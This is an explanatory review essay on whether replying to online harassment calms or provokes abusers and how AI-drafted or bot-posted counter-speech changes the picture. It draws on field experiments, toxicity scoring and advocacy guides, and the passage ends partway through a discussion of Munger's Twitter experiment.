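# Does counter-speech calm or inflame online harassment, and what changes when AI writes the reply?

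## Counter-speech, the tools that assist it, and how escalation is measured

Counter-speech is a reply that opposes, corrects or tries to defuse an abusive post. It is an alternative to moderation, in which a platform deletes the post or bans its author, because it leaves the post up. Its advocates often cite US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who argued in 1927 that the remedy for bad speech is more speech, not enforced silence. Some volunteers now practise it in organised groups. The Swedish Facebook group #jagärhär ("I am here") has imitators in more than a dozen countries, according to *Counterspeech*, Buerger's (2024) literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group. Most people who see abuse do not intervene, though. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only a quarter of the Germans who had seen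 hate speech online had intervened.

Software can now find abusive posts, suggest replies and publish them, which removes some of the reasons people have for not responding. People have long disagreed about whether replying calms harassers or provokes them, partly because they use the same words for different kinds of abuse, replies and results.

### Harassment, hate speech, insults and toxicity

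Strictly speaking, harassment is repeated conduct. The European Union's rules on violence against women, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)105*, require member states to criminalise "repeatedly or continuously" threatening someone online. The digital-rights group CDT points out that a single threat falls outside that offence, although EU lawmakers also criminalised "mob attacks", in which many people target one person.

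The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as any communication that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. A single message can qualify, but abuse of a government or a religious doctrine doesn't. The UN adds that human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) give a usable working definition of an insult in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*. They told annotators to look for an attack on a person rather than on that person's position. Hate speech counted as an insult, but swearing alone did not.

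Toxicity is the loosest of these terms. Researchers mostly take its definition from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive other people away from the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines this definition at length.

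Harassment, hate speech and toxic language overlap only partly. A man who sends his ex-partner forty polite messages a day is harassing her without writing one toxic sentence. A courteous post arguing that some ethnic group can't be trusted with money is hate speech, but software may well score it as mild. Two friends swearing at each other over a football result look toxic, but neither is harassing anybody.

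A finding about one kind of online abuse may not hold for another. Hemphill and colleagues argue that trolling and harassment have different motives and that a treatment for one will probably not work on the other. There are plausible reasons for this. An insult is often written in anger, and its author may have calmed down by the time a reply arrives. Hate speech usually makes a claim about a group that a reply can correct, and the people under attack may not be in the thread. Someone who has harassed one woman for months already knows that she objects, and may want the attention a reply gives. These differences don't prove that replies to sustained harassment fail, but a result from insults on Reddit is only indirect evidence about replies to stalking.

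Two studies of hate speech can start from quite different posts. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) describes some collections of posts that separate hate speech from merely offensive language and others that don't. One collection in African languages includes attacks over politics.

Below, "harasser" means the author of an abusive post that someone answers, whether they are a habitual abuser or lost their temper once. The "target" is the person or group the post attacks, and a "bystander" is anyone else who sees the exchange.

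### The forms a reply can take

The Dangerous Speech Project defines counter-speech broadly, as "any direct response to hateful or harmful speech that seeks to undermine it" (quoted in The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*). Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity add the condition that it be non-aggressive and informed, and Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) find the same condition in much of the literature in their review of 90 papers, *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*. This condition matters for any question about escalation, because if a furious reply doesn't count as counter-speech, a good part of the harm that replies do is excluded by definition. The broad definition is safer, since people do answer abuse with abuse.

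An invented case helps to show the common forms. Dana, a member of a town forum, suggests moving a bus stop. Colin answers that she is too thick to read a timetable and should get back to the kitchen. Other members might reply in any of these ways:

| Form | A reply to Colin's post | Mainly meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Dana wrote the depot's timetables for eleven years." | Bystanders |
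| Appeal to empathy | "She'll be reading that over breakfast, you know." | Colin |
| Warning of consequences | "Half your customers are in this group." | Colin |
| Disapproval | "We don't talk to each other like that here." | Colin and bystanders |
| Humour | "To be fair, the kitchen is the one place the 47 is never late to." | Bystanders |
| Support for the target | "Dana, it's a good idea. Could you post the map?" | Dana |

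Scholars also divide counter-speech into finer categories than these. Chung and colleagues illustrate eight strategies, including counter-questions and pointing out hypocrisy, and Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, list 25. Obermaier and colleagues class humour with insults as a way of punishing the harasser, while Schirch and colleagues class it with methods for defusing and distracting. Either can be right, depending on the joke. Schirch and colleagues also complain that papers on "empathy" often leave unclear whether the reply expresses it towards the victim or the perpetrator. A claim that humour or empathy "works" is therefore useful only alongside the wording of the replies.

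### The four jobs of a tool

Obermaier and colleagues divide counter-speech into phases: noticing the abuse, deciding to act, replying, and handling the aftermath. Some tools also help with the aftermath, such as Instagram's Hidden Words feature, which filters abusive comments out of a user's view. For tools that help answer abuse, drafting a reply is worth separating from posting it, because an unpublished draft can't provoke anyone. This gives four jobs: detecting abuse, deciding whether to answer, drafting, and posting.

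A single tool may do any combination of these tasks. The Reddit bot that Hemphill and colleagues built detected insults, decided whether to answer and posted the replies. It read new comments from across the site and flagged one as an insult only if a machine-learning classifier labelled it so and a grammatical rule also found an insulting word aimed at "you". It replied only in forums on a permitted list. The list left out forums with fewer than 10,000 subscribers, forums that banned bots, and those about mental health, sports, gaming or men's rights, where a pilot had suggested that bots would be unwelcome. The bot also never replied twice in the same thread. The team wrote 35 messages in advance, and the bot picked one at random. It posted unattended, from accounts that team members had first used to comment by hand so that their history looked ordinary.

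Those 35 messages are generic replies, prewritten and sent unchanged to many harassers. A contextualized reply is written for one particular post, now usually by a language model.

Counter-speech tools range from writing aids, which only draft replies, to bots that post unattended. With a writing aid, a person chooses the post, asks for a suggestion, edits it, and then publishes it under their own name or decides not to. Browser extensions fall in between, flagging posts and suggesting replies but leaving the user to decide whether to publish. A volunteer using a writing aid may still face Colin's anger personally. A bot spares the volunteer that, but it can repeat a bad judgement a thousand times before anyone checks.

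Some of those bad judgements begin with detection. On a test set in which half the comments were insults, the classifier in the Reddit study caught 60 percent of the insults, and about 88 percent of the comments it flagged were insults. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the harmless comments. Insults are much rarer in an ordinary forum. If they made up 5 percent of 1,000 comments, the classifier would catch 30 insults and wrongly flag about 77 harmless comments, so most of its flags would be mistakes. The grammatical rule about "you" is meant to reduce those mistakes.

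Classifiers can also mistake counter-speech for abuse. A post saying that nobody should call Dana thick still contains the word "thick" next to her name. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) deals with this confusion between using an insult and mentioning it. An unattended bot that makes this mistake rebukes the person defending Dana.

### Four outcomes in one thread

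Suppose that Ruth, another member of the forum, answers Colin with a line of disapproval and a word of thanks to Dana. Within minutes Colin posts four more insults, three aimed at Ruth and one at Dana, and a friend of his joins in. Then he goes quiet. He had posted ten insults in the forum the week before, and he posts three in the week after. Five people who had only been reading now write sensible comments about the bus stop. Dana, who would have been happy for the exchange to end after one insult, gets notifications all evening, and Ruth discovers that Colin has found out where she works.

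After the reply, Colin's posts improved and bystanders behaved better. But the thread became more hostile, going from one insult to five and gaining a second attacker. The safety and wellbeing of the target and the replier also declined, perhaps by a lot for Ruth. A researcher could therefore report success or failure, depending on whether they recorded only Colin's later posts or only the hostility in the thread.

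Results from real data can be mixed in the same way. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, found that newcomers to hate forums who received counter-speech were less likely to keep posting there, while toxic counter-speech drew more hostility within the same discussion.

Some outcomes are also easier to measure than others. A harasser's later posts are simple to count on a site with public histories, though a fall may only mean that the person has moved to another forum. Wellbeing leaves little public trace, so researchers have to ask people about it, and Schirch and colleagues note that researchers have rarely measured changes in victims, onlookers or perpetrators properly. Many projects count views and likes instead, which reveal very little about whether anyone changed. Buerger reports that most of the counter-speakers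 she and her colleagues interviewed are mainly trying to influence the audience, so an experiment that tracks only the harasser tests for an effect that many repliers were not trying to achieve.

Escalation is a rise in hostility that a reply causes, whether in the same thread, in the harasser's later posts or among bystanders. Backfire means that people who received a reply behave worse, as a group, than comparable people who received none. Ruth's thread looks like escalation, but we can't call it backfire without knowing what Colin would have done if she hadn't replied.

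### The toxicity score and its limits

Colin's insults can be counted by hand, but researchers studying millions of comments need software. For most of the past decade, many have used Jigsaw's Perspective API, which gives each comment a score from 0 to 1 estimating how likely it is to count as toxic. Rudeness alone can be enough, because the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic without expecting it to drive anyone away. The score reflects the model's confidence, not how hostile the comment is, so 0.8 does not mean twice as hostile as 0.4. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, which resembles no real forum. Researchers often use a cut-off, such as 0.7, to classify comments as toxic or not, and frequently don't report or defend their choice.

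The software reads only the first 501 characters of a text and has no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. As a result, according to Hartmann and colleagues, it over-flags African-American English and slurs that a group has reclaimed, misses veiled hate, and gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 when the same insult in English got 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When one team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49 percent.

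This does less damage to a study of replies than it seems if the researchers score everyone with the same version of the tool at the same time, because errors that fall equally on people who got a reply and people who didn't mostly cancel out. Comparisons of last year's scores with this year's don't have that protection. Errors that the reply itself triggers are more of a problem. If Ruth's reply prompts five people to quote Colin's words in order to condemn them, the thread's average toxicity score may rise even though the forum is turning against him.

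Jigsaw's *Perspective API* will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to a notice on its site. After that, researchers won't be able to rerun the scoring behind the published findings, although Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets of text.

### Control groups and the size of an effect

Colin's fall from ten insults to three may not be Ruth's doing, because people attract replies when they are at their worst and tend to look calmer a week later whatever anyone does. A randomized control group deals with this. Researchers find people who have posted abuse and randomly choose who gets a reply. The rest, the control group, also calm down, take holidays and get bored, so a difference between the groups that is too large for luck must come from the reply. When researchers do this with real users of a real platform, it is called a field experiment. Hemphill and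 colleagues analysed 23,756 Reddit users in this way, of whom 2,708 received a bot's message. They deny having a true control group because they say ignoring an insult implicitly condones it. That seems too strict. Ignoring an insult may well condone it, but it is also what would have happened without the bot.

A matched comparison uses replies that people posted on their own. Hickey and colleagues assembled 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers to hate forums: one who got no reply, one who got counter-speech and one who got some other reply. Matching makes the three alike on whatever the researchers recorded, but they may still differ in unrecorded ways that affected who got counter-speech. Perhaps one newcomer's post was cruder, or the newcomer sounded more open to argument. An advantage of matching is that it captures what people write to each other outside experiments, including rude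 replies that an ethics board would be unlikely to let an experimenter send.

If a study randomly assigns users, its result is only about users. To study hostility in threads, researchers have to compare threads. They learn nothing about Ruth from either kind of study unless somebody asks her.

Studies report their results on several scales. For example, if 50 of every 100 harassers who get no reply post another insult within a week, compared with 40 of every 100 who get a reply, the reduction is ten percentage points, or 20 percent in relative terms. A press release may use either figure.

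An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the chance falls from 50 percent without a reply to 40 percent with one, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.67 and the odds ratio is 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Readers often take 0.67 to mean "a third fewer", but the chance fell by only a fifth. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances. For example, a fall from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, also a fifth, has an odds ratio of 0.80.

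Hemphill and colleagues present some figures from a model of how many insults people post as odds ratios, but these figures are ratios of expected counts. The ratio for getting a reply is 1.064, which is multiplied by 0.987 for each percentage point of insults among the user's earlier comments. For a user with no earlier insults, a reply is associated with about 6 percent more insults the next week. The association falls to zero when around 5 percent of the user's earlier comments were insults. At 20 percent, a user who gets a reply posts about 18 percent fewer insults than an unanswered user with the same record.

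A standard-deviation effect is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, which makes studies that use different measures roughly comparable. If toxicity scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and replies lower the average by 0.02, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. If the scores are bell-shaped, about 54 percent of the people who got a reply would be less toxic than the average person who got none, compared with 50 percent if replies had no effect. But insult counts are far from bell-shaped. In the Reddit control group, the average was 1.14 insults in the following week, and one user posted 192.

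## Three views on whether to answer harassment

Writers on online abuse have three views on whether Ruth should have replied to Colin. Some say yes, and many of them would like software to help her. Others think she gave him what he wanted. A third group would say it depends on what she wrote, who she is to Colin, what he was after and who was reading. Almost all of them focus on hate speech or organised trolling of well-known people. Few discuss a man who has pursued one woman for months, and several of the arguments are weaker when applied to him.

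### Answer, and let AI help

The Dangerous Speech Project has made the fullest case for replying, starting with norms, the unwritten rules about what members of a group may say. Offline, parents, colleagues and friends enforce these rules in everyday conversations. Online, strangers talk under few of those constraints, and a thread full of abuse can make abuse seem normal there, while a reply is evidence that it isn't. According to the project's *Research Review*, some people who notice a change in how others talk will change how they talk themselves, and the shift can spread beyond a single thread.

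This mechanism, norm signalling, doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Somebody who already disliked Colin's post sees Ruth object, decides that objecting is safe, and objects too. The Project says the first objector lowers the "epistemic load" on the next one, meaning the confidence people need in their own opinion before they voice it. Colin may keep posting the same things. In a Slovak study of Facebook comments that the Project cites, replies to anti-Roma abuse prompted more supportive comments from others without changing what the abusers wrote.

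#iamhere, the international network that grew out of Sweden's #jagärhär, has made a method of this. The Future of Free Speech, which produced its toolkit with the Project, describes how members send hateful comments to administrators, who choose a few for everyone to answer. Members then write replies and like each other's. Facebook ranks comments partly by likes and replies, so the civil ones climb and the abuse sinks to where few readers scroll.

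Empathy works on the harasser more directly. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American church known for its hatred of gay people, and ran a Twitter account that spread its message. Strangers argued with her, but some talked to her about music and food. She left the church and later said of these strangers, "I came to care what they thought." Benesch, Ruths and colleagues describe a shorter exchange in *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*. One user spent Martin Luther King Day posting racial slurs at another, who kept answering with lines like "still wishing you love". After many more slurs, the abuser apologised.

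A reply can also make abusers worry about the consequences for themselves. When the chancellor of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign refused to cancel classes on a very cold day, students attacked her on Twitter in racist and misogynist terms. Alumni pointed out that employers could read those tweets, and many of the students deleted them. Benesch and colleagues think that the word "racist" has a similar effect on people who don't see themselves that way. They cite a man who wrongly called a new Miss America an Arab, heard from other users that this was racist, and apologised two days later.

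A reply also shows Dana that somebody is on her side, without anyone deleting Colin's post, which he could repost elsewhere anyway. Benesch and Buerger (2024), in *Can AI Rescue Democracy?*, add that repliers benefit too, because many say that practice online makes them readier to speak up against hatred offline. They also hold that answering is a duty, and quote Brandeis's line that "public discussion is a political duty".

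The case for AI starts with the volume of abuse. Suppose a large site gets 10,000 abusive posts a day and a decent reply takes five minutes. Answering them all would take 833 hours, or more than a hundred people working full shifts every day. Software could do it in minutes. It also doesn't get tired, and bots, as Benesch and Buerger acknowledge, "can't be disgusted, frightened, or hurt". Obermaier and colleagues point to experiments in which a chatbot partly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories through long, respectful conversations that no volunteer would have time to hold with thousands of strangers.

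One such tool is an app that The Future of Free Speech has been developing with data scientists at Vanderbilt University. Users give it writing samples and a statement of their values. When they upload an offensive post, a language model drafts a reply in their style, using guidance on reply strategies and a database of extremist slang. The developers say they want to take some of the work out of the process without automating all of it.

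Benesch and Buerger don't want machines to write the replies. They compare it to organising a protest and, because it's raining, sending robots to march while you watch a livestream, so that the slogans are the same but no people have turned up. They would use AI mainly to find posts. For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues interviewed experienced repliers and surveyed ordinary users. Benesch and Buerger report that most of the experienced repliers already knew what to write and wanted help finding abuse. Many people who had never replied did want a coach. The Project has some involvement with machine-written replies, though, as a formal partner of a University of Notre Dame team that has studied how hard it is to get language models to write good ones. The Kroc Institute's *AI for Public Discourse* describes the team's work.

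The march argument raises a problem for the case for AI. Ruth's reply signals a norm because a person bothered to write it. If readers know that a bot answers every rude post automatically, its replies are evidence of the bot's settings but little evidence of what the members think. So when software posts unattended, the speed that makes AI attractive weakens the signal that makes replying worthwhile. A writing aid mostly avoids this problem, because a person still chose to object and put their name to it.

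Benesch and Buerger also argue that AI can't match the wit of people like Hasnain Kazim, a German journalist who, when a hostile reader asked whether he ate pork, replied that he ate only elephant and camel. This argument was a judgement on the models of early 2024, and it has weakened as models have improved. The objection about who is replying is still as strong because it doesn't depend on how well the reply is written.

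Norm signalling can fail even when people write all the replies. A reply has to look like the group's view. If eight members like Colin's insult and only Ruth objects, readers learn that insulting Dana is popular. Colin may also not care about the forum's opinion if he wants to impress people elsewhere. This is usually true of organised hate groups, whose members can take outsiders' disapproval as a compliment.

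The stories of conversion deserve some caution too. Benesch and colleagues searched Twitter for replies that seemed to work, so their collection can't show how often replies fail. They acknowledge that they don't know whether warnings change behaviour beyond the short term, and that the people warned may carry on under a pseudonym. Phelps-Roper changed her mind slowly, through something like friendship, so her case is little evidence of what a single line from a stranger would do.

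It is also awkward to call social cost an alternative to censorship, because a person who keeps quiet for fear of losing a job hasn't been persuaded of anything. In 2013 Justine Sacco, a public relations executive, posted a crude joke about Africa and AIDS before a long flight. By the time she landed, tens of thousands of people had replied angrily, and her employer soon dismissed her. When replies come in such numbers, the harasser may well have a stronger claim to being harassed than the original target. Benesch and colleagues list this kind of pile-on among the things nobody should do, and warn that talk of consequences "can easily swell into threats".

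### Don't answer

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, wrote *Don't Feed the Trolls* (2019), a short guide for public figures, after several people asked it for help with sudden "storms" of abuse. The Center thinks that replying rests on a misunderstanding, because political trolls want to show the argument to as many people as possible rather than win it, on the theory that a few will be converted. In the Center's words, "reacting to trolls really is giving them exactly what they want".

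On this account, a target who replies to a troll shows the post to her own followers, makes a slur look like one side of a debate, and lets the troll know that it hurt. The psychologists Naomi Craker and Evita March, whom the Center cites, found that people who troll enjoy the power to upset others. A wounded reply rewards them, which tends to encourage more trolling.

The Center's best evidence of harassers' motives is a quotation from the style guide of a neo-Nazi website, whose author recommends that followers "troll public figures and get them to whine about it" and marvels that the tactic never stops working. This doesn't prove that the tactic wins converts, since propagandists have reasons to boast, but it does show that at least some harassers want replies and have written instructions for getting them.

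Part of the argument about reach is that a reply can show the abuse to more people than the trolls could. Suppose a hundred troll accounts with a thousand followers each attack a celebrity. She may think 100,000 people have watched, but the Center says these accounts mostly follow one another, so the real audience is not much more than a thousand. If she has 300,000 followers and a tenth of them see her reply, she has shown the abuse to about thirty times as many people as the trolls could reach. Platforms that promote posts with a lot of activity may push the total higher.

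So the Center advises targets to leave the abuse unanswered, block its author at once, turn off notifications and not announce that they are under attack. If the abuse continues or may be criminal, it advises them to take screenshots, report it and ask a specialist organisation for help. Rachel Riley, a British television presenter who had received thousands of abusive messages at a time, writes in *How I deal with trolls* that she used to consider silence weak and tried reasoned debate until the guide changed her mind. She isn't a neutral witness, since the Center thanks her in the acknowledgements, but she had tried both arguing and staying silent.

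Another argument for silence concerns harassers who aren't seeking attention. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm described reactance, an unpleasant state that people feel when someone threatens a freedom they believe is theirs, and that drives them to take it back. Suppose Colin insults Dana because he thinks he may talk to Dana however he likes, and Ruth replies, "we don't talk to each other like that here", in front of people he knows. He can accept the correction and look small, or insult Dana again to show that nobody tells him what to do. If the theory is right, a command should provoke more defiance than a question, and people should be more defiant when the threatened freedom matters a lot to them.

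Online defiance, or reactance, takes several forms. *Typography and Cartography of Reactance*, a study from LMU Munich, showed people posts about climate change, invited them to comment and then measured their reactance with a questionnaire. It concluded that reactance goes beyond resistance and anger. Nobody was rebuking the participants for abuse, though, so the study shows that reactance occurs in comment sections but not how often a reply to abuse provokes it.

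When the harassment is hate speech, a reply defending migrants, for example, can sound like the opposing camp talking, and the harasser then has a group to defend as well as his pride. *Can We Counteract Hate?* (Schäfer, Rebasso and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on hate speech against Chinese people and transgender people. Schirch and colleagues cite it as evidence that standing up for such groups can increase polarisation. Even Benesch and colleagues concede that insults can harden the person insulted, and that people committed to a view usually find a way to fit awkward facts into it.

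People who reply also put themselves at risk, as Ruth found when Colin discovered where she works. The Future of Free Speech wants more people to reply, but advises them to consider first how much of their personal information is online. It suggests replying together with others, or just liking other people's replies.

The Center wrote its guide before language models were in wide use and left out bots, so the case against AI replies has to come from other sources, and much of it comes from people who are open to using them. Obermaier and colleagues worry that a flood of automated messages could drown out real conversation, and that readers may find the messages patronising and react against them. They add that harassers have the same tools. Anyone who wants to punish a replier can now produce insulting memes, faked images and hundreds of comments with very little effort.

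Only some of this applies to Dana. The Center says its guide is for public figures and isn't specifically meant for campaigners. The thirtyfold increase in audience depends on the target having far more followers than the trolls do, so there is no increase in a town forum where every member has already seen Colin's post. For an ordinary person, the argument about reach more or less disappears, and only the arguments about reward and defiance remain.

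The argument about reward depends on what the harasser wants. Some want to upset people, but an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, summarised by Buerger, suggests that many don't start out that way. The researchers told some participants that they had done badly on a quiz, then showed participants either a calm or a hostile comment section. A bad mood and a hostile thread each made people more likely to post something nasty, and the combination had the largest effect. The researchers argue that mood and context explain trolling better than a person's history of trolling does. Someone who snapped at the end of a bad day wasn't looking for a reaction, so ignoring him doesn't withhold a reward.

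Silence also has to be nearly universal to work. Ahmed and Papadopolous, in *Ignoring, Not Engaging, Is The Only Way To Force Online Trolls Back*, promise that "if we all follow these simple steps" the trolls will retreat. But if 200 people see an abusive post and each has an independent 2 percent chance of answering, the chance that somebody answers is about 98 percent. Psychologists have long known that a habit rewarded now and then is harder to extinguish than one rewarded every time, so a community that mostly ignores trolls but occasionally reacts angrily may be training them to persist. Harassers also reward each other. If Colin's friends applaud him, he still gets a reward when Dana stays silent.

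The Center's reasons apply less to bystanders than to the person under attack, whose distress rewards the harasser. When Ruth objects, Colin may enjoy annoying her, but he doesn't learn whether he has upset Dana. A bot has no feelings to hurt, so a harasser who knows he is talking to one should get little of the pleasure that Craker and March describe. This is part of the reasoning behind bots built to keep trolls arguing. It conflicts with the complaint that AI replies feed trolls on a larger scale, unless trolls want visibility rather than distress.

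Drawing attention to harassment doesn't always help the harasser. In Brazil the women's rights organisation Criola collected racist comments about a Black television presenter and put them on billboards in the neighbourhoods where the commenters had posted them. The campaign deliberately gave the comments a much larger audience, and it worked as a rebuke because most of the new audience didn't share the commenters' standards. The #iamhere network also uses engagement to push abuse down the page, whereas the Center expects engagement to push it up. Both could be right, because Facebook ranks the comments under an article against one another, while a reply on Twitter could put the original post in front of the replier's followers.

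The Center's own footnotes leave unsettled whether arguing with people can entrench their views. It cites a well-known study by Nyhan and Reifler to support that claim, and in the same footnote recommends a later paper by Porter and Wood, "The Elusive Backfire Effect". The warning about repeating a rumour while denying it is also about false claims, so it doesn't obviously apply to an insult, which contains nothing to believe.

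The guide's advice to keep records and report abuse is probably its most useful part for one person facing sustained harassment. Blocking hides abuse from the target but leaves it up for everyone else, and a determined stalker can open another account.

### It depends on the message, the sender, the harasser and the audience

The Bavarian research institute bidt published a report by Obermaier and colleagues in May 2026. They wrote it after a workshop of researchers from several disciplines and four practitioners from counter-speech groups and the tech industry. They sort replies into five kinds and don't offer a rule for or against replying. A reply can appeal to empathy, give reasons, invoke norms, punish the harasser with sarcasm or insults, or support the target. In their reading of the research, appeals to empathy, reasons and norms can reduce hateful comments, and support can soften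 the harm to victims, while punishment works less well.

The other conditions come mostly from the Dangerous Speech Project, whose research summary is more qualified than its slogans. A reply's effect depends on how many repliers there are relative to abusers, whether they act as a group, what tone they take, and whether the harasser sees them as popular, authoritative or members of his own group. Benesch and colleagues expect counter-speech to work better on people who hold their prejudices loosely than on committed extremists or those who enjoy a reaction. Replies also reach an audience, so facts that don't persuade Colin may still help a reader who knew nothing about Dana's years at the bus depot.

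This may explain why Benesch and colleagues, who judged replies mainly by what the original poster did next, discourage fact-checking, while Obermaier and colleagues count giving reasons among the methods that work. Changing the subject may involve a similar trade-off. Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling hate speech online*, found that it made bystanders more inclined to ignore hate speech, which could be a success if the goal is a quiet thread but a failure if the goal is to get people to object.

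Obermaier and colleagues see a use for AI at every stage of counter-speech, including the decision to reply, where a tool could show a user how far a post has spread. For the reply itself, they propose that machines could supply arguments, calm wording and patient corrections, while people supply empathy and solidarity and uphold norms, partly because readers rate AI-written messages as less empathic. They think a person should stay in charge of what is posted. They also suggest reading a draft aloud before posting it, or imagining sending it to a much-loved relative.

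They also acknowledge that help has drawbacks. A tool that analyses every thread may exhaust the volunteer it is meant to relieve. Someone whose browser repeatedly prompts them to intervene may feel reactance themselves and do nothing. A public label on hate speech could draw readers to it. And every prompt asking users to deal with abuse shifts some responsibility away from the platform.

Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, reach a similar position by distinguishing AI that assists a human replier, AI that replies alone, and AI that mediates between people who disagree. They find AI that assists a human the most promising and say that hopes for fully automated replies go beyond what the evidence supports.

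The strongest argument for the conditional view is that it can account for mixed results, which are hard to explain if replies simply work or simply fail. Schirch and colleagues describe a Twitter experiment in which appeals to empathy reduced xenophobic posts but warnings of consequences did not. Rieger and Haim describe a later one in which a prewritten warning reduced hate speech but replies that a language model had tailored to each post did not.

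But "it depends" can explain any result after the fact. Ruth needs to know in advance which conditions matter, and the number of combinations grows fast. The five kinds of reply, a human or machine writer, a sender from inside or outside the harasser's group, three types of harasser, and a large or small audience make 120 combinations. With 500 harassers in each, an experiment would need 60,000 people, plus a group that gets no reply. The Reddit bot of Hemphill and colleagues answered 2,708 people. Schirch and colleagues reviewed 25 strategies and say there is little evidence for any of them.

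Even if researchers mapped every combination, Ruth would have to know which one she was in. She has one rude sentence from Colin and can't tell whether he is tired, showing off or starting a campaign, so advice that depends on his motive is hard to follow. An AI tool that could read his past posts might guess his motive better than she can. This is perhaps the best argument for AI in this view, though it would also mean software compiling files on forum members.

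The division of labour assumes that machines are reliable with facts. Obermaier and colleagues cite experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, with more than 79,000 participants, in which 81 percent of what the models told people was accurate. Among the most persuasive models, about one in three checkable claims was false. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but a bot that corrects a lie with an error helps the harasser. Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person checks the facts, and Obermaier and colleagues note that people tend to trust AI suggestions even when they know that AI makes mistakes.

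Few of the sources here are independent of each other. Buerger, who works for the Dangerous Speech Project, co-wrote the piece against outsourcing replies to AI, the interview study with Mun, the taxonomy with Schirch and the bidt report. Haim also contributed to the bidt report. These four works may be right that AI should support people and not replace them, but they are closer to one school of thought than to four separate findings.

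### What the views disagree about

People who hold the three views disagree partly about values. If answering hatred is a civic duty, as Benesch and Buerger believe, Ruth should reply even if Colin gets worse. If the target's peace comes first, a reply that educates fifty onlookers but keeps Dana's phone buzzing all night is a mistake. Experiments can't settle this disagreement, but they also expect different outcomes on five other points, where evidence can show who is right.

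| Point of fact | Those who would answer expect | Those who would stay silent expect | Those who say it depends expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later behaviour: does a harasser who gets a reply post less abuse afterwards? | Yes, out of empathy or fear of the social cost | No, because the reply rewards him | Sometimes, and seldom if he is committed |
| Provocation: does the reply set off more hostility at the time? | Rarely, if it is civil | Often, especially if it is a public reproach | Mainly if it insults, commands or patronises |
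| Bystanders: what do other readers do? | Object too, and support the target | See abuse they would have missed, and sometimes take its side | React according to tone and who has already spoken |
| The machine's part: does AI authorship change the effect? | They split: AI saves labour, but may empty the reply of meaning | Yes, for the worse, because it sounds like a lecture | Less for arguments than for empathy |
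| Scale: what happens as replies multiply? | Civil norms become visible | Abuse gets more attention and threads get noisier | Gains level off and may reverse |

Colin became nastier on the evening Ruth replied but quieter over the following week, so whether a reply provokes a harasser and whether it changes his later behaviour need separate answers.

Bystanders are hard to study from comments alone because most never comment. Ten supportive messages might come from people Ruth encouraged, while a hundred silent readers decide the forum is unpleasant and leave.

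The effect of AI authorship is easy to confuse with the effect of wording. If a volunteer's short warning does better than a language model's tailored paragraph, the reason could be the author, the length, the tone or the tailoring. Separating these requires two tests, one that sends the same words under different names and one that lets people and machines write freely but hides who wrote each reply.

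Scale is the hardest of the five to test. A field experiment on a few thousand users of a site with millions gives a fair estimate of what one more reply does when replies are scarce. It can't show what would happen if every abusive post got a reply within seconds, because harassers would then expect replies and readers might learn to ignore them.

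## What harassers do after a human-written reply

Researchers know more about harassers' later behaviour than about the other points in dispute, because Twitter once made it easy to collect users' posts in bulk. Most of the studies are field experiments in which researchers searched for new posts containing slurs, checked them by hand, and used their own accounts to reply publicly to a random selection. Some researchers call these accounts "bots", but people ran them and wrote the replies in advance, so the replies were generic.

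The abuse was hate speech in all but two of the experiments, one on incivility in political arguments and one on attacks against activists. Some of the hate speech was aimed at a stranger, but none of it was a long campaign against one person.

### Who sends the reply

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, ran the earliest of these experiments in August and September 2015. He selected 242 white men who regularly used offensive language and had tweeted the n-word at another user, excluding exchanges between apparent friends. He sent 191 of them the same message, which included the words "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them", and sent nothing to the other 51.

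Munger varied only the sender. Every account had a cartoon portrait with the same face and smart clothes, but he gave some light skin and typically white names and others dark skin and typically Black names. He also bought followers for some accounts so that they had 500 to 550, while the rest had ten or fewer.

The message clearly worked only when the sender was a white man with many followers. In the first week, men who heard from such an account used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the men Munger left alone, or about one fewer every four days. Over a month the gap shrank to 0.11 a day, or one every nine days, and after two months it was too small to tell from zero. Munger estimates the total at 186 fewer slurs in a month from 50 men.

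This fits the idea that people take their norms from high-status members of their own group. Munger had predicted that the popular white sender would do best, but he had also predicted moderate effects from the popular Black sender and the unpopular white one, which he didn't find. With about 50 men in each group, a few heavy users could shift an average a lot.

One message may have backfired, in the sense defined earlier, among the 84 men who showed their real name or face. No message reduced their use of the slur, and those who received one from a Black account with few followers used it 0.28 more times a day than the control group in the following week. The evidence is weak because five groups drawn from 84 men have only about 17 members each. Munger had expected anonymous users to be harder to influence, but found the reduction only among them.

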